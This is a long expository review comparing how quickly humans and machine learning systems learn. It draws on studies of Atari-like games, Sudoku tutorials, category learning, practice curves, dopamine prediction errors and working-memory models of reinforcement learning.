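The comparison also favors EMPA. The program receives a list of objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to learn to identify them from images. More importantly, its designers gave it the language used to write this family of games, so the correct rules are nearly always among the ones it considers. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the method would work in a world that fits its assumptions less well. For instance, EMPA assumes that objects of the same kind behave the same way, which isn't always true of real objects.

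Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about what this implies. One argued that if ordinary methods match people once given the right knowledge, much of human speed must come from that knowledge rather than a better learning algorithm. Another objected that EMPA isn't deep learning, so it provides no evidence about the gap between people and deep networks. The objection is fair, since nobody gave DDQN the same knowledge. EMPA does show that human speed on these games requires nothing mysterious. But knowing which rules are possible was not enough. When the researchers replaced EMPA's planned exploration with mostly random moves, or removed parts of its planner, it failed on many games about as often as DDQN did.

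### Who learns an abstract strategy quickly

Some of the knowledge that speeds up learning is much less common than the knowledge that objects persist or that keys open doors, which nearly everyone has. In *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?* (2021), Nam and McClelland taught adults a Sudoku technique. In Sudoku, every row, column and 3 × 3 box of a grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. The player had to fill one green cell in a highlighted column. If the 1s elsewhere in the grid rule out every other empty cell in that column, the green cell must be a 1. Each puzzle also contained a decoy digit, which appeared as often as the correct one but left another cell in the column open.

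The researchers screened out 1,714 of 1,985 people, mostly because they had played Sudoku before. The remaining 271 worked through one example step by step and did 25 practice puzzles, with an explanation after every mistake. They then did 64 test puzzles, most of which differed from the practice ones in the digits used, the position of the green cell, or whether a row or a column mattered.

Only 88 people, about a third, mastered the technique during practice, but they learned it quickly. The published version of *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback* (Nam and McClelland, 2024) reports that 55% of the successful learners were using a correct strategy by the third puzzle and 94% by the tenth. New digits did not slow them down at all. Switching from rows to columns made them about 25% slower at first, but this slowdown soon faded. Most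 of the others discovered that the answer was always one of two digits and kept guessing between them.

None of the 40 people who had taken neither algebra nor geometry at high school mastered the technique, compared with 44% of those who had taken both. If those 40 had been as likely to succeed as everyone else, the probability of them all failing would be less than one in a million. The number of years someone had spent in education predicted little by itself.

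Algebra may teach people to learn this way, because the same letter can represent any number. That might explain why new digits caused no trouble. But people chose their mathematics courses or failed to get into them, and whatever helped them there may also have helped them with the puzzles. The later paper is more cautious for this reason, and notes that puzzles requiring people to keep several relationships in mind at once also depend on working memory and general intelligence. Randomly assigning people to mathematics lessons would help separate these explanations.

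Nam and McClelland also trained a neural network designed for Sudoku. It needed 300 different puzzles, shown tens of thousands of times in total, to match the successful learners. It then solved puzzles with new positions perfectly, because its designers had made it treat all positions alike, but it could not solve a single puzzle with new digits. The researchers then made it treat all digits alike too. This added knowledge cut the number of different puzzles it needed by a factor of 12, to 25, the same number people had practised on. However, the network still had to be shown those puzzles 40,000 times in total, or about 1,600 times each.

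In this comparison, people read explanations while the network received only the right answers, which gave people an advantage that had little to do with prior knowledge of Sudoku. Nam and McClelland expected most people to learn much more slowly, if at all, without the explanations, but did not test this.

### Did evolution do the pretraining?

Some of the knowledge people bring to a task may come from evolution rather than their own experience. A popular defence of AI systems is that billions of years of evolution count as training for the human brain, so an adult's few hours of practice are only the last step.

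The genome is too small to store a list of the brain's connection strengths. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on Wellesley College's computer science site, puts it at about 700 megabytes. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives 3 gigabytes, which is the size if each letter takes a whole byte. The brain has 100 trillion synapses, so the genome has one bit for every 17,000 of them. The weights of a leading language model, by comparison, fill terabytes. The Wellesley essay adds that anything the genome stores about language has to work equally well for every language, since a child's genes don't depend on which one the parents speak.

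But useful knowledge can be much smaller than a list of weights. EMPA's assumption that objects of the same kind behave alike would fit in a few lines of code. Foals walk within hours of birth, so a genome of about this size can evidently build a brain that needs little or no practice to walk. Dubey and colleagues cite research in which two-month-old babies expected an object to move as one connected piece. Babies that young have had little time to learn, though this doesn't prove that the expectation is innate. The genome is therefore too small to store everything an adult knows, but it could still hold some knowledge that makes learning faster.

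Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for learning and good loss functions, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime. A loss function is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. In its first stage of training, a language model typically has a simple one, based on how well it predicts the next token. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone*, proposes that the brain has many loss functions, which apply to different regions and switch on at different ages. Together they would work like a curriculum, directing a baby's learning towards faces or voices at the right time. A genome has plenty of room to encode them, but the proposal is still a hypothesis, and nobody has shown how much faster such loss functions would make people learn.

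The best evidence from machines that built-in rewards help learning comes from curiosity. According to the LessWrong post, DeepMind's Agent57 used rewards for novelty to beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games, including Private Eye, on which efficient world-model agents score almost nothing. This result shows how well the program eventually played, not how quickly it learned. The post also argues that evolution's other rewards would take a lot of computation to reproduce, because evolution found them through a very long search in which each of our ancestors' lives was in effect one rollout. Byrnes doubts that rewards explain much of the gap. He thinks the brain uses a kind of model-based learning that nobody has discovered yet.

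Patel and Byrnes deny that people born blind or deaf are less intelligent, a difference we would expect if people learn fast because of all they have seen and heard. The research mostly supports Patel and Byrnes's claim, with some complications.

Rindermann, Ackermann and te Nijenhuis (2020) tested 249 children in South Africa and Austria for *Does Blindness Boost Working Memory?* The blind children scored 14 IQ points higher on working memory than the sighted ones. But working memory is only one part of intelligence, and blind children get a lot of practice at remembering because they can't look things up on a page. *To see or not to see* cites evidence that children blind from birth can develop up to two years later in some respects, perhaps because they have to explore by touch and hearing, which take in less at once than sight. So sight probably speeds up early learning, even if people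 can reach the same level without it.

In *Deaf children's non-verbal working memory is impacted by their language experience*, 27 deaf and 28 hearing children took a test of reasoning with patterns, on which the average score is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. The deaf children averaged 52 and the hearing children 56, a difference that could easily be chance. But the eight native signers among the deaf children averaged 62, while the other 19 averaged 48.

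Eight children are too few to prove that native signers reason better than hearing children, but the later signers' lower scores are consistent with other research. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* reports that deaf children who sign from birth reach the same cognitive milestones as hearing children, and that those who are first exposed to a full language late often suffer lasting harm. *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families* describes mixed results, with deaf children often scoring lower on verbal tests but not on others.

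Byrnes estimates that vision provides more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain. If so, deaf children who learn to sign late still receive nearly all the sensory data that hearing children do. They miss early language, a much smaller stream of at most a few thousand words an hour, but it seems to matter more. This counts against explaining human intelligence by the volume of sensory data. It also counts against the idea that evolution supplies everything important, because children seem to need language from other people early in life.

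### Do people learn by imitation?

How children learn from other people is also disputed. Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, denies in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* that children begin by imitating. He sees babies waving their hands, moving their eyes and finding out what happens. He says there is "no basic animal learning process called imitation" in psychology, only prediction and trial and error. He regards school as a late exception, and points out that squirrels learn all about their world without it.

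His argument is strongest for physical movement. A language model in training is given the exact token it should have produced, but a baby who hears "mama" isn't given the tongue and lip movements that make the sound and has to find them by trying. Byrnes likewise says that the brain has no "true" imitative learning, and in this narrow sense they may well be right.

People also learn from watching others. In an experiment by György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király (2002), 14-month-olds saw an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Many later used their own foreheads, which they are unlikely to have discovered by trial and error, since a hand works well. Far fewer did so if the adult had needed her hands to hold a blanket around herself. The children copied what they saw, but they also seem to have considered why she did it. Adults benefit from watching too, as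 the new Frostbite players did.

Patel's counterexample comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone, and no single person could work them all out. Each generation has to copy its elders before it can improve on them. Sutton accepts this account but calls such learning a small addition to trial and error. Patel wants to explain how people build semiconductors, while Sutton thinks understanding a squirrel would give us most of what we need to understand a person. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* complained that this difference made them talk past each other.

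Patel's example is more relevant to the speed of adult learning. Squirrels don't learn a Sudoku technique in ten puzzles, so whatever they share with people can't fully explain how fast adults learn.

Sutton also has a practical objection to building on imitation. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods relying on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that make better use of growing computing power. He expects language models to lose in the same way, and the argument applies even more directly to EMPA, whose designers wrote its knowledge by hand. Patel replies that imitation gets a model to the point where it is sometimes right, and reinforcement learning can then improve it. Current training methods do need the model to be right sometimes, since GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of answers that are all wrong. It is still an open question whether a system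 could reach that point from its own experience alone with a reasonable amount of computing power.

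## On which tasks do people learn slowly?

Dubey and colleagues slowed people down by hiding the clues in a video game. But people also learn some tasks slowly when nothing is hidden. The classic examples are six sorting problems that the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published in 1961.

### Sorting eight pictures

All six problems use the same eight pictures, which differ in shape, colour and size. The learner sees one picture at a time, assigns it to group A or group B, and finds out whether that was right. Each group contains four pictures. If we ignore which feature plays which part, there are only six ways to divide them. These are three of the six:

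| Picture | Type I | Type II | Type VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large black square | A | A | A |
| Small black square | A | A | B |
| Large white square | A | B | B |
| Small white square | A | B | A |
| Large black triangle | B | B | B |
| Small black triangle | B | B | A |
| Large white triangle | B | A | A |
| Small white triangle | B | A | B |

In Type I, shape alone decides the group. In Type II, shape and colour decide it together, and size is irrelevant. In Type VI, changing any one of the three features moves the picture to the other group. Types III, IV and V each have a one-feature rule with exceptions.

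The 1961 study had only six participants. *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) repeated it with 120 students, who each did two problems. Students continued until they had answered at least 32 trials in a row correctly or had completed 400 trials.

| Problem | Average errors | Average trials to mastery, including the 32 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
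| Type I | 4 | 44 |
| Type II | 13 | 85 |
| Type III | 24 | 122 |
| Type IV | 26 | 127 |
| Type V | 30 | 134 |
| Type VI | 57 | over 190 |

Type VI requires learning only eight labels, so the amount to learn doesn't explain why it is hard. A program that stored one entry per picture, with a learning rate of 1, would guess once for each picture, be wrong half the time and then make no more mistakes, averaging four errors on any of the six problems. People matched the program on Type I but made about 14 times as many errors as the program on Type VI. They were still wrong half the time in their first 16 trials, which showed them every picture twice. The program does better because it has a perfect memory, while people can hold only a few items in working memory.

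Type VI does have a short rule, which is that group A contains the pictures with an odd number of the features "large", "black" and "square". Judging by the number of errors, few people seem to have found it quickly. A short rule therefore helps only if it is the kind people think of trying.

Type II is surprisingly easy by comparison, given that no single feature predicts the group better than chance. In Type V, a one-feature rule is right for six of the eight pictures. Several theories in which people gradually associate features with groups, or generalise from similar pictures, therefore predicted that Type II would be harder than Types III to V. Shepard and his colleagues suggested that people learn to ignore the irrelevant feature, which leaves only four combinations to learn. Nosofsky and colleagues found some support for this when they fitted several computer models to the students'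 errors. The best fit came from ALCOVE, which stores every example and gradually learns how much weight to give each feature.

### Rules that are hard to put into words

Later experiments used pictures that vary continuously, such as lines of different lengths and angles. In a rule-based problem, long lines might belong to group A and short ones to group B. In an information-integration problem, both features count, and the boundary between the groups is diagonal on a graph of length against angle. A line might belong to A if its length on one scale is greater than its angle on another. Length and angle have no common unit, so people can't easily put this boundary into words.

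People start with simple rules that use one feature. *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding* (Ashby, 2026) describes a typical diagonal problem on which the best one-feature rule is right 82% of the time and the diagonal boundary 99.7%. Most people eventually give up the rule on such a problem, but many never do when the groups overlap more. In two small experiments by Ell and Ashby, one of which ran for 2,400 trials, the diagonal boundary was right 69% of the time and the best one-feature rule only 56%, yet about seven of the ten participants were still using a one-feature rule at the end. Someone who already knew both strategies would need roughly a hundred trials of each to be fairly sure which was better, and nobody knows the diagonal one at the start.

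Ashby, Maddox and their colleagues explain the difference with a theory called COVIS, which proposes that people have two competing ways of learning categories. One is to test rules they can put into words, using working memory. The other, procedural learning, gradually links groups of similar pictures to responses through reward. According to the theory, these links can form only during the few seconds that brain activity from the response lasts. Late feedback should therefore impair diagonal learning but not rule learning.

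Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003), in *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, tested feedback delays of 2.5, 5 and 10 seconds. The delays had no effect on accuracy in the rule-based problem but lowered it in the diagonal problem, where more people resorted to simple rules. Ashby adds that people and monkeys learn a rule-based problem faster than the same problem rotated so that its boundary is diagonal, while pigeons and rats learn both at the same speed. This is what we would expect if pigeons and rats had only the gradual kind of learning.

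Critics accept many of these results but doubt that explaining them requires two systems. Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012), in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, point out that a single mechanism could produce the same pattern if the two problems took different amounts of learning, because a disruption could then do more visible damage to one than to the other. They did find a delay effect that passed a stricter test for two mechanisms, but it disappeared when the pattern shown during the wait looked less like the pictures people were sorting. A Chinese experiment, *反馈延迟与掩蔽类型对知觉类别学习的影响*, likewise found that a three-second delay hurt diagonal learning when the screen showed a striped pattern but not when it was black. These results suggest that the harm depends on what people see during the wait, and not only on the passing of time.

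*Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning* (Ell, Ing and Maddox, 2009) found that delayed feedback also hurt rule learning when the rule made heavy demands on working memory.

The usual comparison is also uneven because the diagonal problem depends on two features and the rule on only one. A fairer comparison uses a two-part rule, such as "short, upright lines are A and the rest are B". Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, compared the diagonal problem with a two-part rule, giving feedback either after each picture or all together after every six. With lines, the delay hurt both kinds of learning about equally, as the critics had predicted. With rectangles full of dots, it cut accuracy from 84% to 70% on the diagonal problem but only from 76% to 72% on the two-part rule,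 and a repeat gave almost the same result. Neither side has a good explanation for why the type of picture matters so much.

Those percentages come from the last 100 of 600 trials and exclude anyone who scored below 60% in those trials. Even the successful learners, who got immediate feedback, still got about one diagonal picture in six wrong after 500 trials. People who only had to judge the size of the rectangle did hardly better, at 85%, although a correct rule would have sorted almost every picture. People usually learn faster when a simple verbal rule solves the task, but they don't always master it.

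The best order of examples also depends on the task. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* cites earlier work in which people learned rule-based categories better when similar examples came in blocks, and diagonal categories better when the examples were mixed. The effects were modest, at about half and a third of a standard deviation. The paper tests neural networks on the same kinds of problem to see whether the difference between in-context learning and changes to the weights could explain the human pattern.

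### Direct contests with algorithms

Few researchers have given people and reinforcement learning algorithms the same hard task. Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani (2011) did so in *A Comparison of Human and Agent Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Domains*, using two standard problems in which the learner can't see the whole situation.

In the first, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Finding the prize earns 10 points and finding the tiger loses 100. The player can also use one point to listen, which reveals the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door after listening once loses 6.5 points on average, because 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If two listens agree, the chance of being right rises to 97% and opening a door gains 6.7 points on average, not counting the points used to listen. Players started without knowing any of this.

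Eight engineers from Cambridge University played 3,000 turns in a contest with three algorithms. Four of them saw pictures of a tiger on the left or right and had labelled buttons. The other four saw an apple or a banana and had numbered buttons, which is closer to what an algorithm receives. The algorithms earned significantly more than the engineers, even those who saw the tiger pictures, both during learning and at the end.

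The second problem was to find a prize on a map of 12 squares, where landing on one square lost the player 100 points and 20% of moves slipped sideways. Final scores did not differ significantly overall, although one algorithm, RMAX, scored higher than the people while learning. The best person finished well ahead of RMAX on the map but well behind it on the tiger problem. In an earlier test with 16 other people, only one worked out the map when fruit replaced the pictures of walls.

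According to interviews, people had often drawn an accurate map but struggled to reason about the unreliable sounds in the tiger problem. They also said they became cautious after losing 100 points, whereas RMAX seeks out untried actions because it treats them as highly rewarding until it has evidence otherwise. Boredom probably hurt people's performance too. These problems are small enough for an algorithm to keep a table of every possibility, and all three algorithms build a model of the environment. The result therefore doesn't show how a neural network would compare with people on Atari, but it does refute the claim that reinforcement learning always needs more experience than people do.

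Clarke, Friedrich and colleagues made credit assignment harder in *Human and Machine Learning in Non-Markovian Decision Making* (2015). In one task, people clicked through a series of pictures to reach a goal that opened only if they had already visited a particular picture. Many standard algorithms struggle with this task because they are built on the assumption that the right action depends only on the current picture. People learned the route in under 50 attempts.

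In the other task, 14 people learned whether each of ten pictures required a left or right button press. The researchers delayed the feedback by random amounts, so feedback on one picture could arrive after feedback on the next, making it hard to tell which response it referred to. People were still improving over 400 trials, even though they had practised on four pictures beforehand. When they later did the task with immediate feedback, they were nearly perfect within 40 trials. Familiarity with the task may explain a little of that speed, since they also learned faster when they repeated the delayed version with new pictures.

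Clarke and colleagues compared these results with a policy-gradient algorithm, a simulated network of nerve cells, and Bayesian learners that used all the available evidence. All of them performed about as well as people on the delayed feedback. The policy-gradient result is weak evidence about who learns faster, since the researchers chose the algorithm's learning rate to match the human scores. The Bayesian learners are a more informative comparison because they had no such setting. If even a learner designed to be optimal needs hundreds of trials, people are slow mainly because the feedback contains so little information. On the tiger problem, however, the algorithms' results showed that people could have learned faster from the same feedback.

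### New objects in about six images

People quickly learn to recognise new objects, even though the differences between them would be hard to describe in words. In *An empirical assay of view-invariant object learning in humans*, Lee and DiCarlo generated 128 unfamiliar three-dimensional shapes and arranged them in 64 pairs. On each trial, people saw one shape from a pair for a fifth of a second, at a random size, position and angle against a random background. They then pressed one of two keys and found out whether they were right.

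Accuracy was 65% after one image and 75% after about four, but only 87% at trial 100. It reached 90% of that final level after about six images. On the hardest tenth of the pairs, people averaged about 65% over all 100 trials, and the trend suggested that they might never learn those pairs perfectly.

The researchers then built 1,932 artificial learners, each combining one of seven learning rules with a layer of an image-recognition network already trained on ordinary photographs. The rules used reward to adjust only a simple final stage that turned the layer's output into a choice. All the learners were less accurate than people over the first five trials, but many equalled or beat people by the end. The choice of layer explained 99.4% of the variation in how closely a learner matched people, and the choice of learning rule explained 0.1%. With good visual features already in place, even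 REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, could learn new objects at close to human speed. The small effect of the learning rule may not hold for other kinds of rule, because all seven were simple rules for adjusting one final stage.

COVIS can't easily explain why people are so fast here, because telling two odd shapes apart from any angle is at least as hard to put into words as a diagonal boundary. More likely, people's visual systems already separate most objects well, so they have little left to learn, whereas nothing in ordinary life prepares them to weigh the length of a line against its angle. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which tested it directly.

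### Smooth curves and sudden learners

The speed of learning also changes with practice. People get faster at almost any skill, with large gains at first and smaller ones later. For decades the standard description was the power law of practice, in which T is the average time a task takes after N trials:

T = a + b · N^(−r)

Here a is the best time the learner will eventually reach, b is the extra time at the start, and r sets how quickly that extra time disappears. The main rival is an exponential curve:

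T = a + b · e^(−rN)

On an exponential curve, each trial removes the same fraction of the remaining gap, as in the simple learning rule with a fixed α. On a power curve, that fraction shrinks with practice, as if people were running out of easy things to learn. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) reports that Newell and Rosenbloom examined 15 experiments in 1981 and found that the power law fitted better in every one.

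But Newell and Rosenbloom had averaged each experiment over its participants. Suppose that 32 people each need 10 seconds per problem until they notice a shortcut, and 2 seconds from then on. Nobody improves gradually, but people notice the shortcut at different times:

| Problem number N | People still using the slow method | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 |
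| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 16 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 32 | 1 | 2.25 |

At every point in the table, the average time is exactly 2 + 8/N, which is a power law, although no one took 6, 4 or 3 seconds. The average improves more and more slowly because the quick learners can't get any faster and only the slow ones are still improving.

The same thing happens if people follow exponential curves at different speeds. In 2000 Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted the curves to each person separately in 17 datasets, and the exponential fit better for most people. Evans and colleagues later added an optional slow start to the exponential, and this delayed exponential fit best in a clear majority of the tasks they examined.

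Some people improve in steps. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes a study by Donner and Hardy of about 25,000 people who had each done more than 500 trials of online brain-training exercises. The group averages followed the power law closely, but a single smooth curve best described the learning of only 14% to 22% of individuals, depending on the exercise. The other people's curves had one to three breaks, though many of these people still improved gradually between breaks.

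Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam made a similar argument about animals in 2004. Individual animals often went from hardly responding to responding at nearly their full rate within a few trials, so they concluded that the gradual curves in textbooks came mostly from averaging. Justin Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, followed their suggestion to fit each rat separately, but found that the rats often started responding late and then increased their responding fairly gradually. A model in which learning grows smoothly but doesn't affect behaviour until it passes a threshold fitted just as well, so a sudden change in behaviour doesn't prove that the animal learned suddenly.

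### How long does expertise take?

Some skills take people years to learn. Isaac Asimov took 237 months to publish his first hundred books and a little under four years to publish his fourth hundred, which is about five times as fast. This is consistent with his remark that writing became easier the more he did it, but we can't tell from one career how much of the speedup came from practice and how much from other changes.

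In the best-known study of practice, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) asked violinists at a Berlin music academy to estimate how many hours they had practised alone. By age 18, the best students had practised for about 7,400 hours, good students for 5,300 and future music teachers for 3,400. The study led to the popular idea that expertise takes 10,000 hours, but the time varies too much between people for any single number to work. Chess players in Gobet and Campitelli's 2007 study took about 11,000 hours on average to become masters, but one took only about 3,000 and another more than 23,000.

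Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald combined many such studies in 2014. Deliberate practice, meaning structured work aimed at improving, explained 26% of the differences in performance between people in games, 21% in music, 18% in sport, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. The rest includes starting age, teaching and errors in people's memories of how much they practised, as well as any effect of talent. The share that practice explains isn't purely its effect either, because people who improve quickly have more reason to keep practising. These percentages describe differences between people, so a low one doesn't mean that anyone could become good without practice.

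Even 11,000 hours is little experience compared with what a machine can get. A player who spent all of it on hour-long games would play 11,000 games, while AlphaZero trained on 40 million, more than 3,000 times as many. However, AlphaZero became far stronger than any human master, so these figures reflect practice for very different levels of skill.

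## What happens in a person between a reward and a change of behaviour?

People can learn to recognise a new object from about six images, but they need hundreds of trials to learn a diagonal boundary between two groups of lines. No single learning rate fits both, but for nearly thirty years the standard account of how people learn from reward has been one error-correcting rule, largely because of a discovery in monkeys.

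### The dopamine signal

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that certain cells in the midbrain release when they fire. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings of these cells with the prediction error for delayed rewards, which is r + V(next) − V(now) without discounting. Suppose a monkey learns that juice worth 1 always follows a light:

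| Moment | Calculation | Error | Typical response of the cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives, before the monkey has learned | 1 + 0 − 0 | +1 | Fire more |
| Light comes on, after learning | 0 + 1 − 0 | +1 | Fire more |
| Expected juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 | No change |
| Expected juice fails to arrive | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 | Fire less |

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55% to 80% of the recorded cells followed this pattern.

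Psychologists already had evidence that surprise drives learning. In the 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that one cue predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue together with the first. The rats learned almost nothing about the second cue, although the outcome followed it every time. A prediction-error rule explains this, because the first cue already predicts the outcome and leaves no error to learn from. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues showed that the dopamine signal can cause learning as well as accompany it. They artificially activated rats' dopamine cells during the same kind of training, and the rats did learn about the second cue.

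Reinforcement learning became the standard account because an equation that engineers used to train programs now matched both animal behaviour and recordings from single cells. This account also gave psychiatrists ideas to test, such as the proposal that addictive drugs cause a prediction error that never shrinks. In an article from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Montague recalls that an earlier paper on the monkey data was rejected seven times before it came out in 1996.

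Later experiments found that dopamine cells connecting to different parts of the brain behave differently, and that many don't signal reward prediction errors at all. Dopamine also rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which shouldn't happen if the signal is an error. Dudhabhate and Costa think a small change to the theory, letting value climb more and more steeply near the goal, can explain the rise. They see a more serious problem in evidence that dopamine contributes to learning without any reward. For example, in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025), rats learned relationships between neutral cues, and dopamine release still tracked the errors in their predictions. Such a signal could help an animal learn how its environment works, which is the first half of model-based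 learning.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption that learning advances trial by trial. Thirsty mice heard a short tone and then received sugar water. Mice that waited one minute between trials needed 94 trials on average before they began licking at the sound of the tone, while mice that waited ten minutes needed 8.8, so both groups took about the same total time. Dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after a tenth as many trials with the longer wait, 3.6 instead of 36. With waits of 30 and 300 seconds, mice needed 176 and 17 trials, respectively.

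We would expect this if the amount learned from each reward is proportional to the time since the last one. If the learning rate α = c × interval, halving the interval doubles the number of rewards per hour but halves the amount learned from each, so learning depends only on the total time. In the usual models α is constant, and ten times as many trials should produce much more learning. Nobody has shown that the rule for mice also applies to people. If it does, comparisons that count a person's attempts but ignore the time between them will be misleading.

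Burke and colleagues explain their result with a model in which each reward prompts the animal to learn what came before it, whereas in standard models each cue prompts a forecast of what will follow. An experiment by Qian and colleagues seems to favour forecasting. They weakened a learned cue by giving extra rewards, and the cue weakened more when those rewards came without warning than when another cue signalled them. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* offers a different explanation, that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as alike, so the second cue protects what they learned about the first.

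This dispute is about animals in very simple tasks. A person who gets a reward can also remember what earned it, so even a perfect match between dopamine and prediction errors wouldn't show how much of human learning depends on them.

### Remembering the right key

Collins and Frank (2012), in *How much of reinforcement learning is working memory*, introduced a task to separate reinforcement learning from working memory. In each block, people see two to six pictures and learn which of three keys goes with each. The pictures appear in mixed order, at least ten times each. After every press, people get accurate feedback on whether they were right.

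A learner with perfect memory would need one, two or three presses to find the right key for a picture, each with equal probability. It would therefore make one error per picture on average, however many pictures there were. A learner that slowly updates a separate value for each picture and key would take longer, but the number of pictures wouldn't affect it either. People come close to perfect memory with two pictures and improve much more gradually with six. The simplest explanation is that people rely mostly on working memory until it is full.

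Collins and Frank's approach treats each choice as a mixture of two processes:

choice = w × working memory + (1 − w) × slow learning

w = ρ × min(1, K/n)

Here w is the weight on working memory, n is the number of pictures, K is how many of them memory can hold, and ρ is how much a person relies on memory when all the pictures fit. Memory learns from a single trial, as if α were 1, but its contents fade as other pictures appear. Slow learning corrects its values by a small fraction at a time and keeps them.

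For a person with K = 3 and ρ = 0.9, w is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 with three pictures. With six pictures, w is 0.9 × 3/6 = 0.45, so slow learning controls more than half of the choices. If memory is right whenever the person uses it and slow learning is right half the time, accuracy is 95% with three pictures and 72.5% with six. If slow learning improves until it is right 80% of the time, accuracy rises by 3 points with three pictures, to 98%, and by 16.5 points with six, to 89%. Researchers can therefore see the effect of slow learning more easily in large sets.

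In the 2012 study, variation in one gene was related to people's estimated memory capacity, and variation in another to their slow learning rate. This is weak support for the idea of two separate processes, because genetic findings from samples of about 80 people often fail to replicate.

### A habit in place of a value

For over a decade, researchers who used this task assumed that the slow process was reinforcement learning. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) tested that assumption on seven datasets from 594 people, including children and patients with schizophrenia.

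Each picture has two wrong keys, so when someone makes an error, we can check whether they had pressed that key more or less often than the other wrong one. A person who learns from errors should tend to avoid the wrong key they have pressed more often. People did this when they had few pictures to learn. With six pictures, the tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that included sets of that size. In two datasets it reversed late in learning, when people were more likely to repeat their old mistakes than to make new ones.

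Every model that combined working memory with reinforcement learning predicted that people would keep avoiding past errors. Extra random choices couldn't explain the pattern, because adding enough to hide the avoidance would also have made the predicted accuracy much too low. Stopping the slow process from learning after errors wasn't enough either, because working memory still controls some choices in large sets and steers people away from recent mistakes. Something else must therefore push them back toward those mistakes.

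The model that fit best replaces the slow process with a habit. Compare what happens to the strength of a wrong key, starting at 1/3 with α = 0.1:

| Slow process | Update after a wrong press | New strength |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.333 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.333) | 0.30 |
| Habit | 0.333 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.333) | 0.40 |

The habit process strengthens every press as if it had succeeded, although in the best-fitting version both memory and habit changed less after an error than after a success. The same combination of memory and habit also fit best in a version with 34 people where the feedback was sometimes false, even though false feedback should have favoured a process that averages rewards over many trials.

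The habit process strengthens mistakes as well as correct responses, and on its own it performed at chance in Collins's simulations. It can help a person learn when working memory makes them press the right key more often. In the six-picture example, if memory already holds the right key and the habit process has no preference yet, the person presses the right key on 0.45 + 0.55/3 = 63% of trials and each wrong key on 18%. After ten presentations, with α = 0.1, the right key has an average habit strength of 0.65 and each wrong key 0.45, even if habit has not yet influenced the choices. Once habit does influence them, it favours the right key, which strengthens that key further. The preference that working memory learned from outcomes can therefore persist as a habit after working memory no longer holds the right key.

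In a choice between two options, the habit process ends up with nearly the same preferences as reinforcement learning, so most ordinary experiments can't distinguish them. *RL Debates 5*, a summary on Sensorimotor AI's site of a talk by Collins (2025), describes the habit process as mimicking reinforcement learning without computing values.

Such a process may have a biological basis. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, describe dopamine activity related to errors in predicting actions rather than rewards. According to Technology Networks, the team planned to test whether disrupting this signal prevents habits from forming.

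Collins doesn't claim to have ruled out reinforcement learning in general. A model with all three processes also reproduced the pattern of errors, though the extra process didn't improve the fit. She suggests that people's brains may learn values that have little effect on their choices in this kind of task.

Some evidence for those values comes from later tests. In *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning*, Bera, Fengler and colleagues (2026) fitted a model with working memory and slow reinforcement learning to people's response times as well as their choices. Afterwards, when working memory could hardly help, people tried to choose which of two pictures from different blocks had earned more reward. The model predicted their accuracy to within about 2 percentage points on average without using any data from this test, while a model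 fitted only to choices overestimated it by about 5 points.

A process that ignores outcomes does not directly record which pictures were rewarded more. It might still provide a clue, because people consistently press one key for pictures they have learned well, and those pictures were also rewarded more. Bera and colleagues showed that their model failed without slow learning, but removing slow learning is a different test from replacing it with a habit. Their result therefore makes Collins's account less likely to be complete, but does not refute it.

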